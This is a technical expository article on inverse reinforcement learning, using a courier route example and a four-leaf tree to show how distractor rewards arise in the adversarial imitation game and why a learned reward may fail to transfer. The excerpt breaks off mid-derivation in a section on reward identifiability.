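# Whether a demonstrator is optimal under other rewards, and when a reward learned from behaviour transfers

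## Rewards, optimal policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that an agent is pursuing from the agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for the inverse problem, teaching a machine a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications ranging from helicopter aerobatics to predicting taxi routes. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under another name, for instance using physicians' treatment choices to learn how they weigh risk against benefit (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture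 Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

Many papers call the observed agent the expert. "Demonstrator" is a more careful word, because an agent can perform very well under its own reward, the one it is actually pursuing, but only moderately well under another. This matters because the algorithms try many candidate rewards before reaching an answer. We call every candidate other than the demonstrator's own reward a distractor reward, which is not a standard term.

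### A courier's choice of road

A courier can drive from a depot to a customer by motorway or by back road. The motorway has a toll booth at its entrance and jams on one day in five. The courier cares only about arriving soon.

| Stretch | Minutes | Fuel (tenths of a litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Toll booth | 2 | 0 |
| Motorway, clear | 10 | 10 |
| Motorway, jammed | 40 | 15 |
| Back road | 20 | 6 |

The standard formalism for such problems is the Markov decision process. Here the states are the depot, the clear motorway, the jammed motorway, the back road and the customer's door. At the depot the courier has two actions, motorway and back road; everywhere else the only action is to carry on. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. For example, choosing the motorway leads to a clear road with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability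 0.2. The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes it takes. A policy specifies, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward one step ahead by γ, the reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The value of a policy π under a reward r is the expected discounted total:

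$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

With γ = 0.9, the motorway has a value of −2 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) = −16.4, and the back road has a value of −0.9 × 20 = −18. The motorway is therefore optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher value. But the delay at the toll booth comes at once and the saving comes later, so the back road is better for a less patient courier, with γ below 0.5.

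The suboptimality of a policy under a reward is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - J(\pi, r)$$

Scored by travel time, the motorway is optimal and the back road is suboptimal by 1.6. If the reward is instead minus the amount of fuel burnt, the motorway scores −9.9 and the back road −5.4, so the courier who takes the motorway is now suboptimal by 4.5 without driving any differently. Suboptimality is always relative to a reward, so calling a demonstrator "near-optimal" is incomplete without specifying which reward is meant.

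Whether a policy is optimal also depends on where the agent starts. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) call a policy ε-optimal when its value from the starting states is within ε of the best, and they note that this is weaker than being optimal in every state. A policy can meet this definition and still choose bad actions in states it never reaches.

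Two modifications of the reward are common. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. This makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action a positive probability, proportional to the exponential of the action's value (as Kang derives). With a bonus of unit weight, the courier takes the motorway about 83 per cent of the time. Potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted change in some function Φ of the state, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). These additions cancel along the journey, except for a constant set by the starting state, so the optimal policies do not change.

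### Copying the choices or learning the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, much as one would fit a classifier. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at intersections missing from the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning would instead learn that the demonstrator prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference anywhere. Even when it starts in familiar states, a cloned policy makes small errors that accumulate and carry it into states the demonstrator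 never visited, where its errors get worse.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking a reward to the behaviour it produces. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Entropy regularisation gives a softer rule, in which better actions are more likely but not certain to be chosen. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a method built on this rule as the most popular formulation in the field. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes only that the demonstrator is trying to optimise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

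Ng and Russell argue for learning the reward function rather than the policy because they consider it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). For the courier, "minus the minutes" is a shorter description than a list of what to do at every junction in a county. It also still applies when the roads change. If roadworks begin and the motorway jams on half of all days, its value under the courier's reward falls to −24.5, while the back road's stays at −18. A cloned policy still takes the motorway and does 6.5 worse than the back road. Anyone who has the reward can solve the problem again with the new dynamics and find the back road. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that slight changes in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward carries over and at most needs extending to new states.

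This is a good argument, although Abbeel and Ng called its claim a "presupposition" on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. But the argument is about the demonstrator's own reward, and an algorithm returns only an estimate of it. Since many different rewards can account for the same behaviour, the estimate may differ from the demonstrator's reward in ways that the demonstrations never reveal. Whether a learned reward is as robust as the true one must be proved or measured case by case.

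### The double loop

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning alternate between two steps. The outer step selects a reward under which the demonstrator scores higher than the learner, and the inner step improves the learner on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's version is the easiest to follow. They assume that the demonstrator's own reward is a weighted sum of state features, such as whether a car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane, and that the features are known but the weights are not. The procedure runs as follows.

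1. Start with an arbitrary policy and work out its feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to accumulate.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

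Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward in step 2 as a classifier that tells the demonstrator apart from every policy the learner has tried. Step 4 searches for a policy that the classifier will label as the demonstrator. The loop ends when no classifier of the permitted kind can separate the two by more than ε.

Syed and Schapire recast the procedure as a zero-sum game between a player who chooses a policy and a player who chooses a reward. In the notation of Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the game is

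$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, Π is the set of policies open to the learner, and f is a candidate reward from a permitted class 𝓕. (Ren and colleagues define J over a fixed number of steps without discounting, which changes nothing in the logic.) The reward player widens the gap between demonstrator and learner, and the policy player closes it. In practice the reward player usually takes the learner's history into account: in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each new reward is the one that best separates the demonstrator from all of the learner's policies to date.

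Suppose the learner has reached a policy for which the largest remaining gap, over every f in the class, is ε. If the class contains the demonstrator's own reward, then the gap under that reward is also at most ε. The game therefore guarantees that the learner does at most ε worse than the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, without anyone having to identify which member of the class that reward is.

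The conventional inner step computes a best response, a policy that is optimal for the current reward. The outer step only requires the demonstrator to score higher than the learner under that reward, not to be optimal for it. The best response to a distractor reward can therefore be quite different from the demonstrator's policy.

### Matching, recovering and reusing

The courier's problem is small enough to run the loop by hand. The permitted class contains four rewards: minutes taken, fuel used, and the negative of each. Rewarding the courier for taking longer or using more fuel looks absurd, but Ren and colleagues assume a class that contains the negative of each of its members, so such candidates are normal. The demonstrator takes the motorway, and the learner starts on the back road.

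In the outer step, the demonstrator scores 1.6 higher than the learner when the reward is minus the minutes, and 4.5 higher when it is plus the fuel, which rewards burning as much petrol as possible. The demonstrator scores lower than the learner under the other two rewards. The loop therefore selects the reward for burning fuel, which has the largest gap, and the learner's best response is to take the motorway. The learner now behaves identically to the demonstrator, so the gap is zero under all four rewards and the loop stops.

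If the aim was to match the behaviour, this is a complete success. The new courier drives exactly as the old one did and arrives just as soon. Abbeel and Ng promised only this much. They state that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward and that its guarantee does not depend on doing so. But as Syed and Schapire noticed, a learner that closely matches a poor demonstrator will perform about as poorly. Their algorithm avoids this problem when the designer knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, and it can then outperform the demonstrator.

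If the aim was to recover the reward, the run failed, because someone who used it to learn what the courier cares about would conclude that it is burning petrol. Recovery is the aim for the economists, and for what *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls preference elicitation, where knowledge of the rewards is "a goal by itself". Successful recovery is also hard to define. Arora and Doshi observe that comparing the numbers in two reward functions is of little use, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour.

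The remaining aim is to reuse the recovered reward elsewhere by retraining, which means training a new policy on it from scratch. The reward transfers if the new policy is good by the demonstrator's own reward even though the dynamics, the discounting or the task has changed. In the roadworks example, jams become more frequent. Under the reward for burning fuel, this makes the motorway more attractive, because a jam burns 50% more fuel than a clear run. The retrained courier therefore takes the motorway and loses 6.5 by its own reward, the same loss as a cloned policy. If jams had become rarer instead, the same mistaken reward would have sent the courier down the right road, so one successful reuse is weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct.

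These aims call for different tests, and the usual measure covers only some of what they require. Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, which compares the value of the optimal policy for the learned reward with the value of the demonstrator's policy, both under the demonstrator's own reward. This is better than counting the states in which the two policies disagree, since a single wrong choice can ruin a task. But on the roads as they were during the demonstrations, the reward for burning fuel has an inverse learning error of zero. The flaw shows only if someone repeats the comparison with the roadworks in place. The calculation also requires the demonstrator's own reward, so it works only in experiments where the researcher already knows that reward.

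## A constructed example: a demonstrator outscored under a distractor reward

In the courier example, the loop selected a reward for burning fuel, and the courier's route happened to be optimal for both that reward and the courier's own. The procedure does not ensure this. Ren and colleagues write that under a proposed reward the demonstrator "merely needs to score higher than the learner", so a third policy may score higher than both.

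### A tree with four leaves

Ren and colleagues illustrate the point with a binary tree. An agent starts at the top, turns left or right twice, and ends on one of four leaves. The demonstrator turns left both times. Each reward in their caption is 1 at the demonstrator's leaf and 1 at one other leaf, and they describe the demonstrator as optimal under none of these rewards. Taken literally, these values produce a tie for the highest reward, which makes the demonstrator optimal. The variant below removes the tie by setting the reward at the other leaf to 2. The variant's numbers and the calculations that use them are ours.

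The leaves are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The demonstrator goes to leaf 1, and its own reward r is positive there and zero at the other leaves. For i = 2, 3, 4, the distractor reward fᵢ equals 1 at leaf 1 and equals 2 at leaf i.

| Reward | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (own reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaf 1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Leaf 2 |
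| f₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Leaf 3 |
| f₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Leaf 4 |
| Even mixture of f₂, f₃ and f₄ | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Leaf 1 |

The demonstrator scores 1 under every reward in the table, which is optimal under r but 1 below the optimum under each distractor. The outer step can still legitimately choose each distractor at some point. For example, under f₃ the demonstrator outscores any learner that goes to leaf 2 or leaf 4.

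Suppose the learner starts at leaf 2. The reward player can put the demonstrator ahead by 1 with r, f₃ or f₄, and picks f₃. The learner's best response is leaf 3, where it outscores the demonstrator by 1. The reward player then picks f₄ and the learner moves to leaf 4. Next, the reward player picks f₂ and the learner returns to leaf 2. If the reward player responds only to the learner's latest policy and breaks ties in favour of distractors, this cycle never ends. Every best response is correct for its reward, but the learner never reaches leaf 1 and scores zero under the demonstrator's own reward.

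A reward player that shifts weight gradually between rewards, instead of jumping, breaks the cycle. In any weighted mixture of the four rewards, leaf 1 gives a reward of 1 and leaf j gives twice the weight on f_j. The demonstrator is therefore optimal for a mixture exactly when no distractor has more than half the weight. An even mixture of the three distractors meets this condition, since each has a weight of one third, even though the demonstrator is not optimal for any of the three alone.

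For example, suppose all the weight starts on f₃ and the reward player takes gradient steps of size 0.1 to increase the demonstrator's score minus the learner's. The learner's best response is leaf 3. The demonstrator then scores 1 less than the learner under f₃ and 1 more under each of the other three rewards, so each step moves 0.15 of the weight away from f₃ and divides it equally among the others. After four steps, f₃ has a weight of 0.4, and the mixture assigns rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 to the four leaves. The learner's best response is now leaf 1, where it matches the demonstrator under every reward, so the weights stop changing. A new learner trained on the final mixture also chooses leaf 1.

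### Settling for the demonstrator's score

The learner's four trips to leaf 3 seem wasted, since the aim was to imitate an agent that never goes there. A less demanding inner step would search for a demonstrator-competitive response, meaning any policy that scores at least as well as the demonstrator on the current reward. Going to leaf 1 qualifies whatever the reward player does. Under f₃, going to leaf 3 also qualifies, so the outcome depends on where the learner searches.

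*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a search that stays close to the demonstrator's data by assigning very low values to actions absent from it. The paper illustrates this with a similar tree, in which the reward player places a spurious reward on a random leaf. Because the data contain no right turns, the pessimistic learner always goes left and reaches the demonstrator's leaf without exploring the rest of the tree. On the four-leaf tree, the same search returns leaf 1 under f₃, although the best response is leaf 3.

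Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, keep the search local by another method. They reset the learner to states that the demonstrator visited and work backwards from the last decision. Under f₃, the learner starts at the left-hand fork, where turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives nothing, so it learns to turn left. It then starts from the top, where a left turn now leads to the reward of 1. A right turn leads to the other fork, which the demonstrator never visited and where the learner has not been trained. If it happens to turn left there, it finds the reward of 2; otherwise it gets nothing and settles on leaf 1. Either way it scores at least as well as the demonstrator, which is all the method guarantees. Under f₂ it would always find the 2, because leaf 2 is a single turn off the demonstrator's path.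 A local search thus tests the reward near that path but may not test it elsewhere.

If the loop starts again from f₃ with a learner that returns leaf 1, the learner matches the demonstrator immediately. The gap is zero under every reward, so the reward player leaves f₃ unchanged and the loop ends in the first round, four rounds sooner than before. The imitation is perfect. But retraining on f₃ with an unrestricted search produces a policy that goes to leaf 3, which is worth 0 under the demonstrator's own reward.

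The trips to leaf 3 were useful because each one reduced the weight on f₃. A learner that stops once it reaches the demonstrator's level never collects this evidence against the reward. One full search at the end would expose f₃, but the shortcut is meant to avoid full searches.

### Why competing with the demonstrator is enough for the policy

Ren and colleagues prove that the shortcut is safe as far as the policy is concerned. Suppose the loop runs for T rounds in a task of H steps. In round t the reward player chooses f_t and the learner plays π_t. The proof assumes that the permitted class 𝓕 contains the own reward r, and it asks something of each player. The learner must compete with the demonstrator on average over the rewards that come up:

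$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi_E, f_t) - J(\pi_t, f_t)\big] \le \mathrm{Reg}_\pi(T)$$

The reward player must have no regret. This means that, looking back over all T rounds, no single fixed reward would have separated demonstrator from learner much better than the rewards it actually chose:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi_t, f)\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi_E, f_t) - J(\pi_t, f_t)\big] \le H\,\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)$$

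where Reg_f(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. Gradient updates with suitable steps have this property. The player who jumped from f₃ to f₄ to f₂ does not, since sticking with r would have beaten its choices in every round.

The loop outputs the mixture π̄, which picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The proof has four steps.

1. The value of π̄ is the average value of π₁ to π_T, so its shortfall under r is the average of their shortfalls under r.
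2. Since r belongs to the class, this average is no larger than the average shortfall under whichever fixed reward in the class makes it largest.
3. By the no-regret property, that largest average exceeds the average shortfall under the rewards actually chosen by at most H·Reg_f(T)/T.
4. The learner competes with the demonstrator under those rewards, so the average shortfall under them is at most Reg_π(T)/T.

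Together these give

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T} + H\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T}$$

The argument doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal for any reward, or the learner to find an optimal policy. With enough rounds, the last term vanishes, leaving only the learner's average shortfall relative to the demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for a learner that competes with the demonstrator in every round. The weaker requirement allows algorithms that are guaranteed to keep up only on average, including some that plan inside a learned model of the environment.

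The inequality compares two policies under one reward, r. The last reward, f_T, appears in the proof only as one term in a sum that measures how the learner did against the demonstrator. Nothing in the proof limits how high an unrestricted search could score on f_T. If the learner goes to leaf 1 of the four-leaf tree in every round, neither the learner nor the reward player has any regret, and the bound is exactly zero. The bound is still zero if the reward player chooses f₃ in every round, including the last. Ren and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and their algorithms return a policy, not a reward.

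### Which rewards are in equilibrium

The game itself rules out f₃ to a degree. An equilibrium is a policy and a reward such that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. If the learner uses the demonstrator's policy π_E, the gap J(π_E, f) − J(π_E, f) is zero for every f, so the reward player gains nothing by switching. The learner gains by switching only if some policy scores higher than the demonstrator's under the current reward. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the reward makes the demonstrator optimal.

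This also covers equilibria in which the learner uses another policy. In a zero-sum game, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so any equilibrium reward forms an equilibrium with the demonstrator's policy. The equilibrium rewards are therefore the rewards in the class that are also in the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal.

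On the tree, f₃ fails this test, while r and the even mixture pass. The loop with the local search stopped at an equilibrium policy, but its reward was not an equilibrium reward.

Best responses do better, by a standard argument for zero-sum games. Let f̄ be the average of the rewards chosen over T rounds. If each π_t is optimal for f_t, then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\pi_E, \bar f) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_t, f_t) - J(\pi_E, f_t)\big] \le H\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T}$$

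The left-hand inequality holds because no single policy can score higher on the average reward than the average score of separate policies, each optimal for its own f_t. The right-hand inequality follows from the no-regret property, provided that the demonstrator scores at least as high as the learner's average under at least one reward in the class. So the demonstrator becomes nearly optimal for the averaged reward, though not necessarily for the last one. The left-hand inequality fails with demonstrator-competitive responses. In the run that stopped at f₃, the middle expression is zero but the suboptimality is 1.

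An equilibrium reward can still be useless. The class that Ren and colleagues assume contains the negative of each reward and every mixture of its members, so it includes half of f plus half of −f, which is zero everywhere. Every policy, including the demonstrator's, is optimal for this zero reward, so it is always an equilibrium reward under their assumptions. Retraining on it could produce any behaviour. Best responses can rule out a reward like f₃, under which they outscore the demonstrator, but they provide no evidence against a constant reward.

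### The price of a full search

The argument for accepting these limits is that the alternative can require far more interaction. Swamy and colleagues consider a tree with H levels and |A| actions at each fork, where every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. Until the learner finds the rewarded leaf, each failed attempt rules out only one more leaf. To guarantee even half of the best possible value, it needs on the order of |A|^H interactions. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves, and the learner may have to restart the search when the outer step produces a new reward.

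With resets to the demonstrator's states, the learner faces a series of one-step choices instead. At each stage it starts from a state that the demonstrator reached, tries an action, and follows the policy it has already learned for the remaining steps. Swamy and colleagues show that an iteration then needs interactions of the order of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\frac{H^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

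to reach a training error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Doubling the horizon squares the cost of the full search, but multiplies this figure by only about eight, apart from the logarithm. That comparison is a little flattering, because the final policy can fall short of the demonstrator by as much as εH². Keeping the shortfall fixed as tasks get longer means shrinking ε in proportion to 1/H², which raises the growth from H³ to H⁷. This is steep but still polynomial.

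A loss of εH² can actually occur, as Swamy and colleagues show with the example of a cliff. One wrong action in the first state sends the agent over the edge, and it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Suppose the task has 100 steps and the learner makes this mistake one time in ten but is perfect everywhere else. Training spreads its resets evenly over the demonstrator's path, so only a hundredth of the practice is in the first state, and the average training error is 0.001. In use, every episode begins in the first state, so the expected loss is about 10. Training only from the real starting state would have shown an error of 0.1, a much better warning of that loss.

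Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no interaction, so resets are worth using only if they have some other advantage. Swamy and colleagues describe a corridor with three rows, where the goal is to stay out of the bottom row and the demonstrator keeps to the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A cloned policy goes straight ahead on the first step, as the demonstrator did, and if it then slips, it fails for the rest of the episode. A learner that uses resets and rolls out whole continuations can find out which mistakes matter, which cloning cannot do. In this example, it learns to move up a row first, so that a slip lands it in the middle.

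They also propose a compromise, FILTER, which resets to the demonstrator's states with some probability and otherwise starts the episode normally. The shortfall is at most the smaller of two bounds, one quadratic in the horizon and one linear, each with its own training error. They tested FILTER on three simulated walking tasks and two large mazes, using 25 demonstrations for each walking task and a standard dataset for the mazes. FILTER found strong policies faster than the standard game on four of the five tasks. Resetting half the time worked best for walking, and resetting every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. All of these results are policy scores, and none involved retraining on the final reward.

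A local search can also go wrong if it stops too early. Swamy and colleagues construct a tree with three branches at each fork, where the learner must choose between always left, always centre and always right. The demonstrator always goes left. Under what they too call a distractor reward, it beats the other two policies by 3, but a path that combines centre and right beats the demonstrator by 1. A learner on "always centre" evaluates going right once and then returning to centre. That path scores well, so the learner switches to "always right", which loses to the demonstrator by 3. The next update switches it back, and it never settles on the demonstrator's policy. In an appendix, they prove that resets work inside the loop if the search runs long enough to return a demonstrator-competitive response, meaning one that scores within εH² of the demonstrator on every reward in the class.

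Resets that are easy in a simulator are often impossible outside one. For example, nobody can place a real robot in mid-air halfway through a backflip. Ren and colleagues therefore replace resets with a learner that estimates the value of actions from a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrator's. This learner also satisfies the condition of their theorem, under technical assumptions about the environment and the value estimates.

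Another way to economise is to start the learner from a cloned policy. Several studies have found that this helps surprisingly little, because the policy deteriorates early in the adversarial training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward, which still starts at random. The four-leaf tree shows the mechanism: a learner that begins at leaf 1 and then improves itself on f₃ will move towards leaf 3. Their bound on the shortfall after K rounds includes the term

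$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\big[J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi_1, r)\big] - \big[J(\pi_E, f_1) - J(\pi_1, f_1)\big]\Big)$$

where π₁ is the cloned policy and f₁ the initial reward. If the clone goes to leaf 1 nine times in ten and to leaf 3 otherwise, the demonstrator leads it by 0.1 under r and trails by 0.1 under f₃, so the term is 0.2/K. For a perfect clone it would be zero. The wrong reward therefore does its damage in combination with flaws in the policy, and mostly early on, while K is small.

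Xu and colleagues propose to pretrain the reward as well as the policy. They note that if a demonstrator is only assumed to be optimal, even a constant reward can explain its behaviour, so they assume that it is entropy-regularised. The logarithm of its action probabilities is then a potential-shaped version of its own reward, and they prove that shaping does not change the difference in value between any two policies. One round of cloning therefore gives both a starting policy and a starting reward. On the tree, such a demonstrator with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would reach leaf 1 about 48 per cent of the time and each other leaf about 17 per cent. The logarithms of the exact frequencies differ by 1, which is also the difference in the demonstrator's own reward between leaf 1 and any other leaf. The method relies on the visits to other leaves, so it cannot recover this difference from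 a demonstrator that always goes to leaf 1, like the one in the example.

### Demonstrators that the learner cannot reproduce

The argument so far assumes that the learner can behave exactly like the demonstrator. Ren and colleagues leave open how errors accumulate in their method when the learner cannot. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case, which is common in robotics. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates, and a self-driving car may fail to recognise a hand gesture that a human driver would understand. Resetting the learner to the demonstrator's states can then waste effort. For example, a robot gains little from learning to finish a backflip from the halfway point if it can never get there itself.

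The problem is intractable in general. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a result by Jia and colleagues (2024) to show that, for some environments and policy classes, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class, which can be exponential in the horizon, even if it can query the exact value of any action under the demonstrator's policy. The obstacle is computation and interaction rather than a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe another algorithm that makes near-optimal use of demonstrations, but it must know the dynamics and compare every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

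They therefore look for a condition that makes the problem manageable. Let A_f^π(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more an agent would score under f by taking action a in state s and then following π than by following π throughout. Let ρ_E be the distribution of states that the demonstrator visits. Their measure, reward-agnostic policy completeness error, is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[\max_{a} A_f^{\pi}(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E,\, a \sim \pi'(s)}\big[A_f^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \Big)$$

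The large brackets contain the best one-step improvement that any action could bring at the demonstrator's states, minus the best improvement that a policy available to the learner could bring. The outer maximum takes the worst case over current policies and rewards. The learner can do well on this measure without copying the demonstrator's actions, as long as it has other actions that are nearly as good.

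With unlimited demonstrations, a reset-based learner then falls short of the demonstrator by at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi + H^2\epsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{n}}$$

after n rounds, where ε is the error of the policy search. More interaction reduces the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but the first is a fixed cost of the learner's limitations. It grows linearly with the horizon and not quadratically, which is the main achievement of the proof. The guarantee is still weaker than it looks. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no shortfall can exceed H, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1. Because ε_Π is a maximum over every reward in the class, one distractor that rewards something the learner cannot do is enough to spoil it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition overlooks cliff-like tasks, where no policy can recover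 from a mistake.

When the learner cannot follow the demonstrator, their analysis favours resetting it to states that the best policy within its reach would visit. They test this with a method named GUITAR. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze in which a barrier blocks the demonstrator's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. The standard game failed, and so did FILTER, which reset the robot to states on the far side of the barrier. When a time limit, rather than a barrier, put the second half of the maze out of reach, GUITAR learned faster than both. In another set of tasks, the learner's limbs and joint ranges differed from the demonstrator's, so resetting to the demonstrator's states would have meant deforming the robot's body. GUITAR again learned faster than the standard game. However, these main experiments gave GUITAR a considerable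 advantage, because the reset states came from the best achievable policy, which is what the learner was trying to find. In practice, the data would have to come from a weaker policy that the robot can execute.

When the learner cannot match the demonstrator, the set of rewards in equilibrium also changes. The gap no longer closes, so the reward player prefers the reward that puts the demonstrator furthest ahead of every policy the learner can use. If the way to leaf 1 on the four-leaf tree is blocked, the learner can still collect 2 under any single distractor, but nothing under r. Among the four rewards and their mixtures, only the demonstrator's own reward, r, is now in equilibrium. The constant reward drops out because it leaves no gap. Singling out r in this way is luck that comes from the class being small. Suppose a robot that cannot jump watches a basketball player dunk. The player's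 purpose was to score, which the robot could do with a layup. But if the class includes a reward for jumping high, that reward may separate the player from the robot better than the reward for scoring does. It would then be in equilibrium even if the basketball player never cared about height.

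## Proofs about one environment: which rewards behaviour can reveal

In the game between learner and reward player, the equilibrium rewards were those under which the demonstrator is optimal. These rewards do not depend on the algorithm. If an observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, we can use algebra to determine how much the observer can learn about the reward.

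### The condition for optimality

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal when the reward depends only on the state. Write r as a column with one entry per state, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a for the matrix that results from taking action a in every state. The value of following the policy satisfies V = r + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single deviation pays. A deviation leaves the reward of the current state unchanged and alters only where the agent goes next. The demonstrator's action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to:

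$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The inequality has one row per state, and every row must hold. Setting r to zero makes the left-hand side zero, so the zero reward satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment. So does any constant reward, because the rows of both matrices sum to one and the constant cancels when they are subtracted. No number of demonstrations can rule out either. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions, which uses linear programming to find the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. The rule gives a definite answer, but it reflects the observer's preference, not evidence about the demonstrator.

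If the reward can also depend on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel and become part of the comparison. The courier makes only one choice, at the depot, so the whole feasible reward set comes down to one inequality:

$$r(\text{take motorway}) + 0.9\,\big[0.8\,r(\text{clear}) + 0.2\,r(\text{jam})\big] \;\ge\; r(\text{take back road}) + 0.9\,r(\text{back road})$$

The courier's motorway trips are optimal under the courier's own reward, the reward for burning fuel and the zero reward, so watching another thousand such trips would not rule out any of these rewards.

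The zero reward is consistent with the courier's behaviour only because an indifferent agent might happen to take the motorway every time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a demonstrator who takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If such a courier never uses the back road, they must strictly prefer the motorway, which rules out the zero reward. This assumption helps only modestly, however. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment larger than one state with two actions, some pairs of rewards have exactly the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

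### What choice frequencies add

A demonstrator with an entropy bonus takes better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better they are. Let λ be the weight on the bonus and V(s) the value of state s, including future bonuses. The demonstrator then chooses action a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] - V(s)\big]\Big)$$

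Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that behaviour says nothing at all about V: any function v of the state can take its place. To check this, choose any v and define r by the formula. The value function for that reward is the only solution of

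$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\big]\Big)$$

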